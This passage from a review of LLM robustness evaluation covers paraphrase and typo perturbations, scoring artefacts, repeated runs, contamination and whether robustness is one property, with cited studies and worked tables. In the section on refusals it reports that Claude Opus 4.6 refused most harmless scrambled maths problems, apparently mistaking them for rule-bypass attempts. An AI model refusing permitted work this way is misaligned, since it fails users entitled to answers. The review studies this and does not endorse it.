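| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

The correlation between performance and robustness, calculated from the published scores of all 14 models, is 0.98 on WikiTQ and −0.11 on FinQA. Much of the difference is due to Llama 3.1 8B, which solved almost no FinQA problems but had the highest robustness score. A model that fails a problem in every layout has no gap between its best and worst results, so it scores as robust. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the FinQA correlation would be 0.61.

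Consistent failure also complicates the relationship between accuracy and consistency in a much larger study. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but −0.51 among smaller models. The five weakest models scored between 22% and 27%, within a point of one another on every benchmark, as they would if each always picked the same option number.

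A model can also be consistent by declining to answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and graded the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B each got about 1% right. Llama, which declined to answer about 95% of the time, received different grades across paraphrases on 4% of questions, while Qwen did so on 47%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, all five models with an accuracy of 94% or 95% in the main comparison had mixed results on between 15% and 17% of problems. Accuracy was therefore a good predictor of consistency on GSM8K, which these five models had nearly mastered, but a very poor one on SimpleQA, where Llama and Qwen knew almost none of the answers.

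None of this contradicts the claim about mastery, which concerns the top of the scale. But the straight line should not be extended to models that cannot beat guessing on every dataset, because all nine models in the IBM-led study could.

Larger models do not always lose less accuracy under perturbation. Faghih and colleagues found that bigger models in the Qwen3 family were on average both more accurate and more stable. But *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that when the wording changed, larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84) and less on a reading test and a medical test. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which changes the names and numbers in mathematics problems in several languages, losses grew with size among Gemma models and shrank with size among gpt-oss models. Supporters of the competence view can accept such results because they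 tie robustness to mastery of a particular task, not to size, and because a small model that barely beats guessing has little accuracy to lose.

### Whether perturbations are interchangeable

The analysis of variance is weaker evidence than the team takes it to be, because it tests effects on accuracy, not consistency. It would miss any perturbation that turned some wrong answers right and an equal number of right answers wrong.

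An effect of 0.5% is also larger than it sounds. Most of the variation in whether answers are right comes from some problems being harder than others, so any other factor accounts for only a small share. For the largest effect, that of noise on RewardBench, 0.5% of the variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between the average accuracies under different noise conditions. This is modest, but other studies report accuracy drops of this size as signs of brittleness.

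The team also pooled results from its nine models. If tabs impaired one model and random strings impaired another, the pooled averages might show almost no effect of either. The conditions were a narrow sample too. None of the variants added a distractor, removed a premise or put a false step into the model's working, so the analysis does not show whether those changes affect models the way tabs do.

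### The Princeton result on difficulty

The IBM-led team concluded that competence at the task matters most for robustness and that traits of the model matter comparatively little. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study of AI agents appeared in the previous section, seem to have found the opposite. They split the GAIA tasks by the benchmark's three difficulty levels. Every model was less accurate on harder tasks, but robustness had no systematic relation to difficulty. They suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on its ability to reason about the task.

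The two studies conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness to tool faults and changed environments stayed stable across difficulty levels, but they make an exception for reworded instructions, the part of their study closest to the IBM-led team's paraphrases. Most models also scored near the maximum for faults and environments, so those scores had little room to vary.

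Robustness to rewording did depend on the task. On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, most leading models lost little accuracy when the instructions were reworded, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to how much freedom an agent has. A customer-service agent can take only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, but on GAIA a slight misreading can send the agent on a completely different web search. This supports the idea that robustness depends on both the model and the task, though the reason here is the task's structure rather than the model's mastery of it.

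The scores themselves can also produce opposite results from the same behaviour. Imagine an agent that tries 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, once with the original instructions and once with reworded ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with original instructions | 95 | 40 |
| Lost after rewording | 3 | 15 |
| Gained after rewording | 3 | 15 |
| Solved with reworded instructions | 95 | 40 |
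| Retention ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same result both times | 94% | 70% |

The retention ratio, which Rabanser and colleagues use, shows no relation between robustness and difficulty, but consistency falls by 24 points as difficulty increases. A researcher would therefore conclude that difficulty doesn't matter or that it matters a great deal, depending on which score they used.

The range of tasks also differed. The six datasets in the IBM-led study range from film reviews, where accuracy averaged 97%, to science questions, where it averaged 45%. GAIA's levels all come from one benchmark and average 55 tasks each, so a weak relation would be hard to detect. Across models, the Princeton results even slightly favour the competence view, because robustness on GAIA was among the few measures that improved noticeably in newer and more accurate models.

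### What a robustness score adds to accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the claim that capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep replacing mastered benchmarks with harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn to send those tasks elsewhere, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. The two gpt-oss models on BoolQ are a mild case of this difference.

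Accuracy is often enough for ranking models. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, models ranked in nearly the same order on paraphrased questions as on the originals, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Similarly, Wenzel and colleagues found that corruption tests on images added almost no information once ordinary error was known.

Rankings are less reliable when models have similar accuracy. Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models with average accuracies from 24% to 87%, so small shifts could hardly reorder them. In the ToRR study, most models had similar scores, and rankings often differed between table layouts. Averaging over about ten layouts made the rankings much more stable, and 50 problems in two layouts gave about as reliable a ranking as 100 problems in one. Testers who dropped perturbations because they thought accuracy was enough would therefore measure accuracy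 less well.

It is harder to tell whether a model can master a task completely and still fail when the wording changes. The brittleness share that Romanou and colleagues measured was smaller for the more accurate commercial models, but well above zero. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, allowed to reason at length, solved all 137 of the competition problems in its sample as originally worded and averaged 97.2% across the paraphrases. Because the original score was perfect, any change had to be a drop. People who checked about 1,250 pairs also agreed that both versions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, so paraphrases that changed the question could account for the whole loss of 2.8 points.

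The IBM-led team suggests that models may already be suitable for deployment in sensitive uses when the task is an older one they have mastered. But even on film reviews, where every model was at least 95% accurate, models changed their answer at least once on 6% to 19% of reviews. That may be acceptable for sorting reviews, but not for a medical decision. A model would need an accuracy of about 99.8% to guarantee, from accuracy alone, that it gets 95% of problems right on all 24 variants.

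The team acknowledges that it tested no closed models, because of the cost, and used only light changes that preserve meaning. It warns that its conclusions may not extend to strong attacks, changes that alter meaning, or agents that use tools. The arithmetic is limited in the same way, because it covers only the variants used to calculate accuracy. A model could be 99.8% accurate on rephrased versions of the bakery problem and still add the loaves of bread.

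## When a lower score is not a loss of robustness

All three views rely on measured drops in accuracy, but some drops don't reflect how well a model reasons. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of word problems and 80% of the misspelt versions. The typing errors may have made some problems unsolvable, or the scoring program may have rejected correct answers. The drop may also be due to chance, or the model may have memorised some of the originals.

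### Whether the problem survived the change

Deleting "of" from "packs muffins in boxes of 6" leaves "packs muffins in boxes 6", which could mean six boxes. A wrong answer to this version does not show that the model is brittle.

One automatic safeguard is an entailment test, in which a language model judges whether one text follows from another. Golsefid requires most altered problems to entail the original. This catches lost information but not harmful additions. If a tester adds "It also sold 2 trays of 10 muffins that day", the altered problem still entails every original sentence, but the answer changes from 53 to 73. Golsefid therefore also has a model judge confirm that any added material is irrelevant or unnecessary. The final test suite contains 4,473 tests that passed the checks for their type.

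In addition to using the GPT-5 judge, which rated 99.8% of 2,400 cases intact, Romanou and colleagues had three experts label 35 examples of each risky change on each benchmark. The experts agreed with one another on 89% of cases and with the judge on 94%. The 94% is hard to reconcile with the 99.8%. If both figures refer to the same yes-or-no question, the judge flagged only one case in 500, so people must have flagged about 6% of cases to disagree with it that often. If Claude Opus 4.5 could only guess the answers to damaged questions, they could explain about 3 of the 6.5 points it lost under word-level changes.

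The annotators and the judge also saw the original beside the altered version, so they could use the original to fill gaps in the altered one. The model being tested is given only the altered version. A stricter check is to have people solve that version without seeing the original.

Even carefully written tests can contain many faults. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built at Google, of elementary tasks with text and images, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four, a seed and three variants. Four people tried each seed, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three of them solved its seed. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

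But people were given only the seeds to solve. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The family's other three prompts had 11 failures in total. The family had passed the audit, but nobody knows whether people would also find that variant harder.

A tester who finds a damaged problem should remove it from both conditions. Removing only the altered version would leave different problems in each condition, and a difference in their difficulty would look like an effect of the change.

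### Paraphrases that make a problem easier

Conversely, a new wording can hide brittleness by making the problem easier. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write their paraphrases. Two of the Llama models lost no accuracy on average even with the least successful of three paraphrase styles, and the spread between styles suggests that some styles raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The models may cope well with rewording, but Romanou and colleagues point out that language models tend to standardise the text they rewrite, which may make it easier for models to process.

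One remedy is to have people write some of the paraphrases. Another is to have GPT-4o tidy the original and use the tidied version as the baseline, so that both versions share its style. Neither would make GPT-4o's paraphrases representative of how a hurried customer writes, but they would show whether its style was hiding a loss.

### When the scoring fails

A scoring program that looks for "53" may reject "fifty-three". Such rejections lower the measured accuracy, but they create a false drop only if they are more frequent after the perturbation. This can easily happen, because changing the layout of a prompt often changes the layout of the reply.

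Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions for each, and scored the results in two ways. The first was the usual method, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, so the model never writes a reply. For two of the benchmarks with open answers, the usual method extracts the answer by fixed rules. The second method let the model reply freely and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

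On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under the usual scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to half a point with the judge. The models' rankings also became more stable. In the table below, the first two columns of figures give the average rank correlation between pairs of wordings, where 1 means that both wordings put the models in the same order. The last column comes from people who graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings.

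| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same grade under all 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The judge made almost no difference on MATH, where the rule-based scorer already recognised equivalent expressions. The problem is therefore crude scoring, and good rules can be as reliable as a judge. On the multiple-choice sets, the switch also let the models write a reply, which may account for part of the improvement.

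Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of evaluation. The last column supports this only for averages. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed across wordings when the judge scored its answers. But when people graded its answers to 50 questions, 7 switched between right and wrong under at least one wording. On GPQA Diamond, about half switched. Better scoring removed most of the variation in average accuracy, but individual answers still changed, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

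Model judges make mistakes as well. Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly identical results. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it flagged 3% of them as possibly correct. Such a review cannot find wrong answers that the judge accepted. To check a drop in score, the tester should have an auditor review equal samples of accepted and rejected answers from both conditions, without knowing which condition each answer came from.

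### Refusals and unfinished answers

A model can also score lower because it doesn't answer. When Golikov and colleagues scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by an average of 52%, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4. They attribute Claude's drop to refusals, because it declined most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules, but they did not test this.

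A refusal fails someone who needs the answer, but it is poor evidence about reasoning because the model never attempted the problem. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems. On the changed versions, it solves 40, gets 5 wrong and refuses 55. Its accuracy has fallen to 40%, but it solved 89% of the problems it attempted. The 89% may be too generous, since the model might have refused the harder problems. If it had attempted all 100, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 40% to 95%. A tester can report that range along with the number of refusals.

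Kelly and colleagues do something similar. They count refusals as failures in their main score because the tasks are harmless, but they also recalculate the scores with refusals counted as correct. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time. But the main score requires every attempt in a family to succeed, so those refusals lowered it from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Length limits can also lower scores. Golikov and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer and counted any answer that reached the limit as a failure. A model that must first unscramble a problem has fewer tokens left for solving it, so some of the drop in score may come from the limit. Rerunning the unfinished answers with a higher limit would show how much.

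### Why one run is not enough

Imagine two models that each solve 80% of 100 problems, both in their original form and when misspelt. The first ignores spelling completely but has an 80% chance of solving any problem on any attempt. The second has no randomness at all, but the spelling determines whether it solves 32 of the problems. It solves 16 only in their original form and 16 only when they are misspelt. Running each version once gives the following results, on average for the first model and exactly for the second:

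| Result | First model (chance only) | Second model (spelling only) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 64 | 64 |
| Right only on the original | 16 | 16 |
| Right only on the misspelt version | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong on both versions | 4 | 4 |
| Results that differ when the same version is repeated | 32 in 100 | 0 in 100 |

Only the last row distinguishes the models, and filling it in requires repeated runs. The calculation is short. For a given problem, let q be the chance that the model solves the original and r the chance that it solves the altered version. If the attempts are independent, one attempt at each version gives different results with probability

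> D = q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)

Two attempts at the same version differ with probability 2q(1 − q) for the original and 2r(1 − r) for the altered one. The average of these is

> N = q(1 − q) + r(1 − r)

Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves

> D − N = (q − r)²

The difference is zero if the change has no effect on the problem and positive if the change helps or harms. Its average over all problems is 0 for the first model and 0.32 for the second. Two runs per version are enough to estimate the difference, though more runs reduce the noise.

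Choosing problems based on a single run creates a false drop even without a perturbation. If a tester keeps only the problems that the first model solved in that run, the model's baseline is 100% by construction, but it will solve only about 80% of them on the next run. The tester should use one set of runs to choose the problems and another to measure the baseline.

*ReasonBENCH* illustrates how much scores can vary between runs. It tests 12 models with ten strategies for using them, such as answering directly or searching through partial solutions, and runs each combination 30 times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the best strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs, so running each once would fail to identify the better one almost a quarter of the time. Comparing single runs of an original and an altered prompt could mislead in the same way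 if their true accuracies are close.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, but setting it to zero left about as much variation as setting it to 0.7. Improving the prompts and the programs that extract answers raised average scores but barely changed the spread between runs. With 30 runs, the typical 95% confidence interval was less than 2 points wide.

Humanity's First Exam measures the effects of repetition and rewording together. Each model tries each prompt six times, and Kelly and colleagues use the results to estimate the chance that it would succeed on all of 16 attempts, four at each of the four prompts in a family. This score is deliberately harsh. If a model gets one prompt right five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts are free of errors, so its score on that prompt is 0.33. If it solves the other three prompts every time, it is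 right in 23 of its 24 attempts, but its score for the family is still 0.33.

The five leading models solved 96% to 98% of prompts on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the family score, which requires success on four prompts. That requirement is enough to explain the drop, even if the models have no special difficulty moving from one wording to another. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scored 93.8% when it had to get the same prompt right four times. If its failures on the four prompts were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual score was higher, at 80.5%.

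Scoring each repeat separately makes it easier to see why a model lost points. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes solved. The consistent failures could reflect a missing ability or a difficult wording, but six failures in a row on an otherwise easy task are unlikely to be due to chance.

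### Memorised originals

A model's training text may include benchmark questions and their answers, which is called contamination. Contamination raises the model's score on the original questions, so a perturbation that prevents the model from recognising a question can lower the score without making the question harder to reason about.

Suppose a model can solve 75% of one type of problem by reasoning, but scores 95% on a public set because it has memorised some of the answers. If memorisation does not help it on reworded versions, it scores 75% on them, a drop of 20 points. The 95% figure overstated how well the model solves new problems, but the rewording did not impair its reasoning.

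To separate the two, a tester can write new problems of similar difficulty, alter them in the same way and compare the drops:

> effect of memory ≈ drop on public problems − drop on new problems

If accuracy on the new problems falls from 75% to 73%, then about 2 points of the 20-point drop come from the change and 18 from memory. This estimate assumes that the two sets are equally sensitive to the change. It also misses any help from memory that survives the change, since a model may still recognise a famous problem despite a few typos.

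Golsefid cites researchers who tested models on new problems and attributed part of the drop to memorisation. Kelly and colleagues wrote new seeds and published only 112 of their 544 prompts. For the 12 leading models, scores on seeds and variants never differed by more than 4.5 points, as one would expect if the models had memorised neither. However, Kelly and colleagues had kept only prompts that at least one model in a trial group failed, which also tends to make seeds and variants equally difficult.

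### Comparing unequal doses

If a model loses 10 points to typing errors and 2 to distractors, it may be more sensitive to typing errors, or the tester may have used a lot of typing errors and mild distractors. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they compare a large dose of one drug with a small dose of another.

In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points under the most harmful word-level change and 1.9 points under the most harmful padding. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, while padding adds five characters to each end of the prompt. The figures compare only those particular settings, so they don't show that the model is generally three times as sensitive to word-level changes as to padding.

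Matching the share of characters changed, which is how Golsefid measures magnitude, does not make the doses equal. Each of these additions to the bakery problem has 49 characters:

- The bakery also sold 7 loaves of bread on Monday.
- The bakery is on a quiet street beside the river.

The arrangement of a problem's text also affects the score. Golikov and colleagues wrote the same problems in a grid in two ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 competition problems when the text ran along the rows, with every other row reversed, which left many words readable. Its score fell to 65% when the text ran up and down the columns, which broke up every word.

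Testers can set the severity of a change in better ways, depending on their purpose. To predict performance in use, they can match the typing errors found in real messages. To compare types of change, they can adjust each type until it slows people down by the same amount. Plotting scores against severity for each type also shows whether the difference between types holds at more than one level. Comparing two models on the same altered problems avoids most of the difficulty, because both models face changes of the same severity.

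### A minimal design

A modest experiment can deal with all of these problems. Suppose a tester wants to know how typing errors and distractors affect a model:

1. Collect 200 public problems and write 200 new ones of similar difficulty, keeping the new ones private.
2. Make a light and a heavy version of each change, with doses based on real messages. Together with the original, this gives five versions of every problem.
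3. Have people solve the altered versions without seeing the originals. If a version is ambiguous or has a different answer, remove that problem from the comparison in both conditions.
4. Run every version five times with the same model settings and a generous length limit. This takes 10,000 answers, about three times as many as Humanity's First Exam needs for each model.
5. Record each answer as correct, wrong, refused or unfinished, and audit the grading in both conditions.
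6. Compare the versions problem by problem, and use the repeated runs to estimate how much of the change is due to chance.

Five runs are a reasonable compromise. Suppose the model has about an 80% chance of solving each problem, and the effect of the change varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points. On 200 problems, the standard error of the drop is then 4.2 points with one run per version and 2.3 with five. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.4, so after the first few runs it is usually better to add problems than more runs.

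The results for heavy typing errors might look like this:

| Stage of the analysis | Original | Misspelt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public problems, first scoring | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| After removing damaged problems | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| After correcting the grading | 93% | 83% | 10 points |
| New problems, with the same corrections | 82% | 77% | 5 points |

The first analysis would have reported a drop of 18 points. The best estimate is that the typing errors lowered the score by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 9.5. The drop is 5 points larger on the public problems, which may come from memory, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, so the tester would need more problems to rule out chance.

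## Whether the same models fail under every kind of change

If robustness is a single property, models should rank in the same order under every kind of change, and training a model to withstand one kind should help it withstand the others. The competence view also predicts a constant ranking, because it treats harmless changes as interchangeable noise. If robustness is several properties, some models should rank differently under different kinds of change, and training on one kind should help mainly with that kind.

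A fair test has to compare how far each model's accuracy falls from its own baseline, because a ranking by accuracy on the changed problems would mostly reflect how good each model is at the task.

### Two models that swap places

Golsefid tested four models on the 100 grade-school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had turned into templates. The models were o4-mini, a reasoning model; gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini, which are general-purpose; and phi4-mini, a small model with public weights. Newer models have since replaced all four. Six of the seven families of change keep the answer the same. Each of these six has five levels of severity, and together they supplied 4,084 tests. The table gives Golsefid's stability score, the average that gives larger changes more weight.

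| Kind of change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Distractors | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Context load (padding with on-topic material) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
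| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

gpt-4o-mini copes well with typing noise and badly with context load, and phi4-mini does the reverse. The swap remains after dividing by each model's baseline. gpt-4o-mini keeps 96% of its baseline under typing noise and 73% under context load, while phi4-mini keeps 65% and 107%. (The gain may only reflect which padded problems passed the validity checks.) The collapse points agree: phi4-mini collapses under typing noise at level 2 and never under context load, and gpt-4o-mini collapses under context load at level 3 and never under typing noise.

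A crossing like this is more informative than a difference in averages, which could arise just because one kind of change was harsher. But chance can produce a crossing too, so the gaps have to be large relative to their standard errors. The 737 context-load tests come from only 100 problems, and answers to versions of the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. In the worst case, the tests carry no more information than 100 independent answers. The 13-point gap under context load is then about twice its standard error, and the 38-point gap under typing noise is about six times its standard error. The crossing is therefore probably real, though the gap of under 5 points with distractors could easily be due to chance.

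The cause of the drop is less clear. gpt-4o-mini's accuracy had already fallen sharply, to below 71%, at the mildest level of distractors, and it was 68% over all levels, so adding more distractors apparently did little further harm. A model that has trouble ignoring irrelevant facts should do worse as more are added, so the loss may come partly from something else that longer prompts change, such as how the model writes its reply. When the scoring program could not find a marked answer, it took the last number in the reply, which could cause a correct solution to be scored as wrong.

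One solid case of two models swapping order is enough to refute the claim that a single number ranks all models under all harmless changes, but it can't show how common such swaps are. The four models form six pairs, and the other five pairs never swap in the table. That is weak evidence that robustness is a single property, because o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash stayed within 3 points of their baselines on everything except conflicting instructions, which left little loss to compare.

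Conflicting instructions made all four models perform worse. Three of them kept 77% to 79% of their baseline performance, though they differed under other kinds of change. The drop could reflect a shared weakness or a shared tendency to obey the user, depending on how much authority the added instruction should have.

### Eight models and four groups of changes

Brittlebench tests more models and a wider range of changes. The next table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The number in brackets is the model's rank, with 1 for the smallest loss.

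| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 (1) | 1.87 (2) | 1.56 (4) | 0.38 (3) |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 (7) | 0.77 (1) | 4.75 (6) | 5.66 (8) |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 (4) | 5.41 (3) | 0.83 (2) | 0.49 (4) |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 (5) | 16.47 (7) | 0.95 (3) | 0.60 (5) |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 (6) | 7.17 (5) | 0.79 (1) | 1.18 (7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 (3) | 6.65 (4) | 1.88 (5) | 0.88 (6) |
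| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 (2) | 10.51 (6) | 5.31 (7) | −0.01 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 (8) | 21.61 (8) | 14.78 (8) | 0.00 (2) |

A rank correlation measures how well two of these columns agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With n models, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks,

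> rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Take word-level changes and padding. GPT-5 is seventh in one column and first in the other, so its d is 6 and its d² is 36. Llama 3.1 70B adds 16, Qwen3 8B adds 4, and four other models add 1 each, while Llama 3.1 8B is last in both and adds nothing. The sum is 60, and the correlation is 1 − 360/504, or 0.29. The same calculation for every pair of columns gives:

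| | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Padding | | 0.24 | −0.48 |
| Added material | | | −0.45 |

The table neither shows a common factor nor rules one out. The six correlations average almost exactly zero, which suggests that robustness is not a single property, but they come from only eight models. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the 95% interval around 0.29 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8.

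These figures are unstable. Romanou and colleagues also report losses on just three of the benchmarks, using most of the same changes. For the same eight models, the correlation between losses from word-level changes and losses from padding is −0.55 on those three benchmarks, instead of 0.29. Adding three more small models makes it −0.67, which would pass a significance test for eleven models.

Weak models have few correct answers to lose when a question becomes harder to read, but they can still lose them all by failing to answer in the required form. Llama 3.1 8B probably failed this way. When the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks at both ends, its accuracy was 10.7%, far below blind guessing, so many of its replies can't have contained a readable answer. These results therefore don't show that resisting typing errors makes a model worse at handling padding.

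The groups themselves hide a further problem. Each figure comes from whichever change in the group did most harm, so one column can compare different changes. The word-level figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from runs of spaces inserted at random points in the text, while the figure for GPT-5 comes from typing errors. The losses from single changes are easier to interpret:

| Model | Typing errors | Runs of spaces |
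|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.32 | 9.42 |

Typing errors lowered Claude's score about half as much as Qwen3 8B's, but extra spaces lowered it five times as much. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the losses from these two changes is about −0.16, even though Brittlebench puts both changes in the same group. All three Qwen models lost under 3 points to the extra spaces, while the three Llama models lost between 5 and 10. The cause may therefore be something that models from one developer share, such as the way they split text into tokens.

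Brittlebench has two paraphrase styles, one that changes the words and another that changes the sentence structure. The eight models rank almost identically by their losses under these two styles, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but quite differently under two ways of corrupting words. GPT-4o wrote both sets of paraphrases, so part of the agreement may reflect how each model handles GPT-4o's prose. Still, the contrast suggests that testers should use the data to decide which changes belong together instead of relying on how similar the changes look.

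The ranking of models also depends on the task. On GSM8K, Qwen3 32B lost 45 points to padding and Llama 3.3 70B lost under 5, although the two had lost similar amounts to padding on the multiple-choice benchmarks. On the programming problems of HumanEval, word-level changes cut both models' scores to under 2%. The models copied the corrupted words into their programs, writing "i nt(numbe r)" for example, so the programs would not run. Romanou and colleagues point out that the logic of such a program can still be sound. A robustness score for word-level changes would mix these failures with mistakes in reasoning.

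### Rankings that move and rankings that stay put

People who use leaderboards care more about whether the ranking of models stays the same than about how far scores fall. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change, and found that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

The figure overstates how much the ranking changed. Six models can be ranked in 720 different orders, and even a swap between two neighbours with nearly equal scores counts as an alteration. Since each version ran only once, chance must account for some of the swaps. Most of the changes left the order roughly as it was. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rank correlation with the original order averaged above 0.8 for 13 of the 15 changes. The exceptions were padding with quotation marks (0.67) and with line breaks (0.63).

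The best evidence against the idea of separate properties comes from *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, which compares changes in vocabulary with changes in sentence structure across 23 models. A language model made the vocabulary changes by replacing words with synonyms. For the structural changes, a program parsed each sentence and chose a suitable transformation, such as active to passive, and the language model applied it. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points, and changes in sentence structure lowered them by 1.6.

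The ranking of the models on MMLU barely changed when the questions were reworded. The study measures this with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse. It was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure, so at least 99% of pairs kept their order under each. The original scores are therefore a good guide to which of two models would do better on reworded MMLU questions.

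However, as in the study by Lunardi and colleagues, the original scores were so far apart (from 13% to 86%) that small losses could hardly reorder the models. The size of each model's losses is a better measure of robustness. Across all 23 models, losses from synonyms and losses from sentence structure have a rank correlation of 0.46, calculated from the published scores. Without the four weakest models, which had little accuracy to lose, the correlation falls to 0.06. With only 19 models, the true value could still be as high as 0.5, but a correlation near 1 is very unlikely.

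Model rankings were also less stable where scores were closer. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, tau was 0.93 for synonyms and 0.87 for sentence structure. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth when synonyms replaced the original words, and gpt-oss-120b rose from fourteenth to ninth when the sentence structure changed.

The synonyms were sometimes poor, which complicates the comparison. One question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer, "Hierarchy of needs", is the name of his theory, but the altered version replaces it with "Ladder of necessities". Another option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". These changes would make the question harder for a psychology student who knew the standard terms, but not for someone who had never heard of Maslow. If many substitutions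 were like this, part of the 7.7-point loss reflects how much a model relied on knowing technical terms. That could also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, and why the losses from synonyms were unrelated to the losses from changes in sentence structure, which kept the original terms.

### Competition problems, scrambled and rewritten

Robustness looks much more like a single property when the changes are severe. Golikov and colleagues tested eight models on competition problems scrambled in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the five open-weight models, average losses reached 54%, although several scored well on the original problems. All the models did fairly well when the scrambling only replaced or wrapped words. The open-weight models did poorly when it reversed text or spread it over a grid, and two of them scored zero when it broke words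 into single characters. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the pattern, but its losses came mostly from refusals.

A single scale that ranks changes by severity and models by strength would produce roughly this pattern. But nearly all of these tests also require the model to restore the text before solving the problem. A model that is poor at this will do badly on most of the 13 versions, however well it resists distractors, for example. It may also reach the length limit before finishing. On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens, close to the limit, and solved none.

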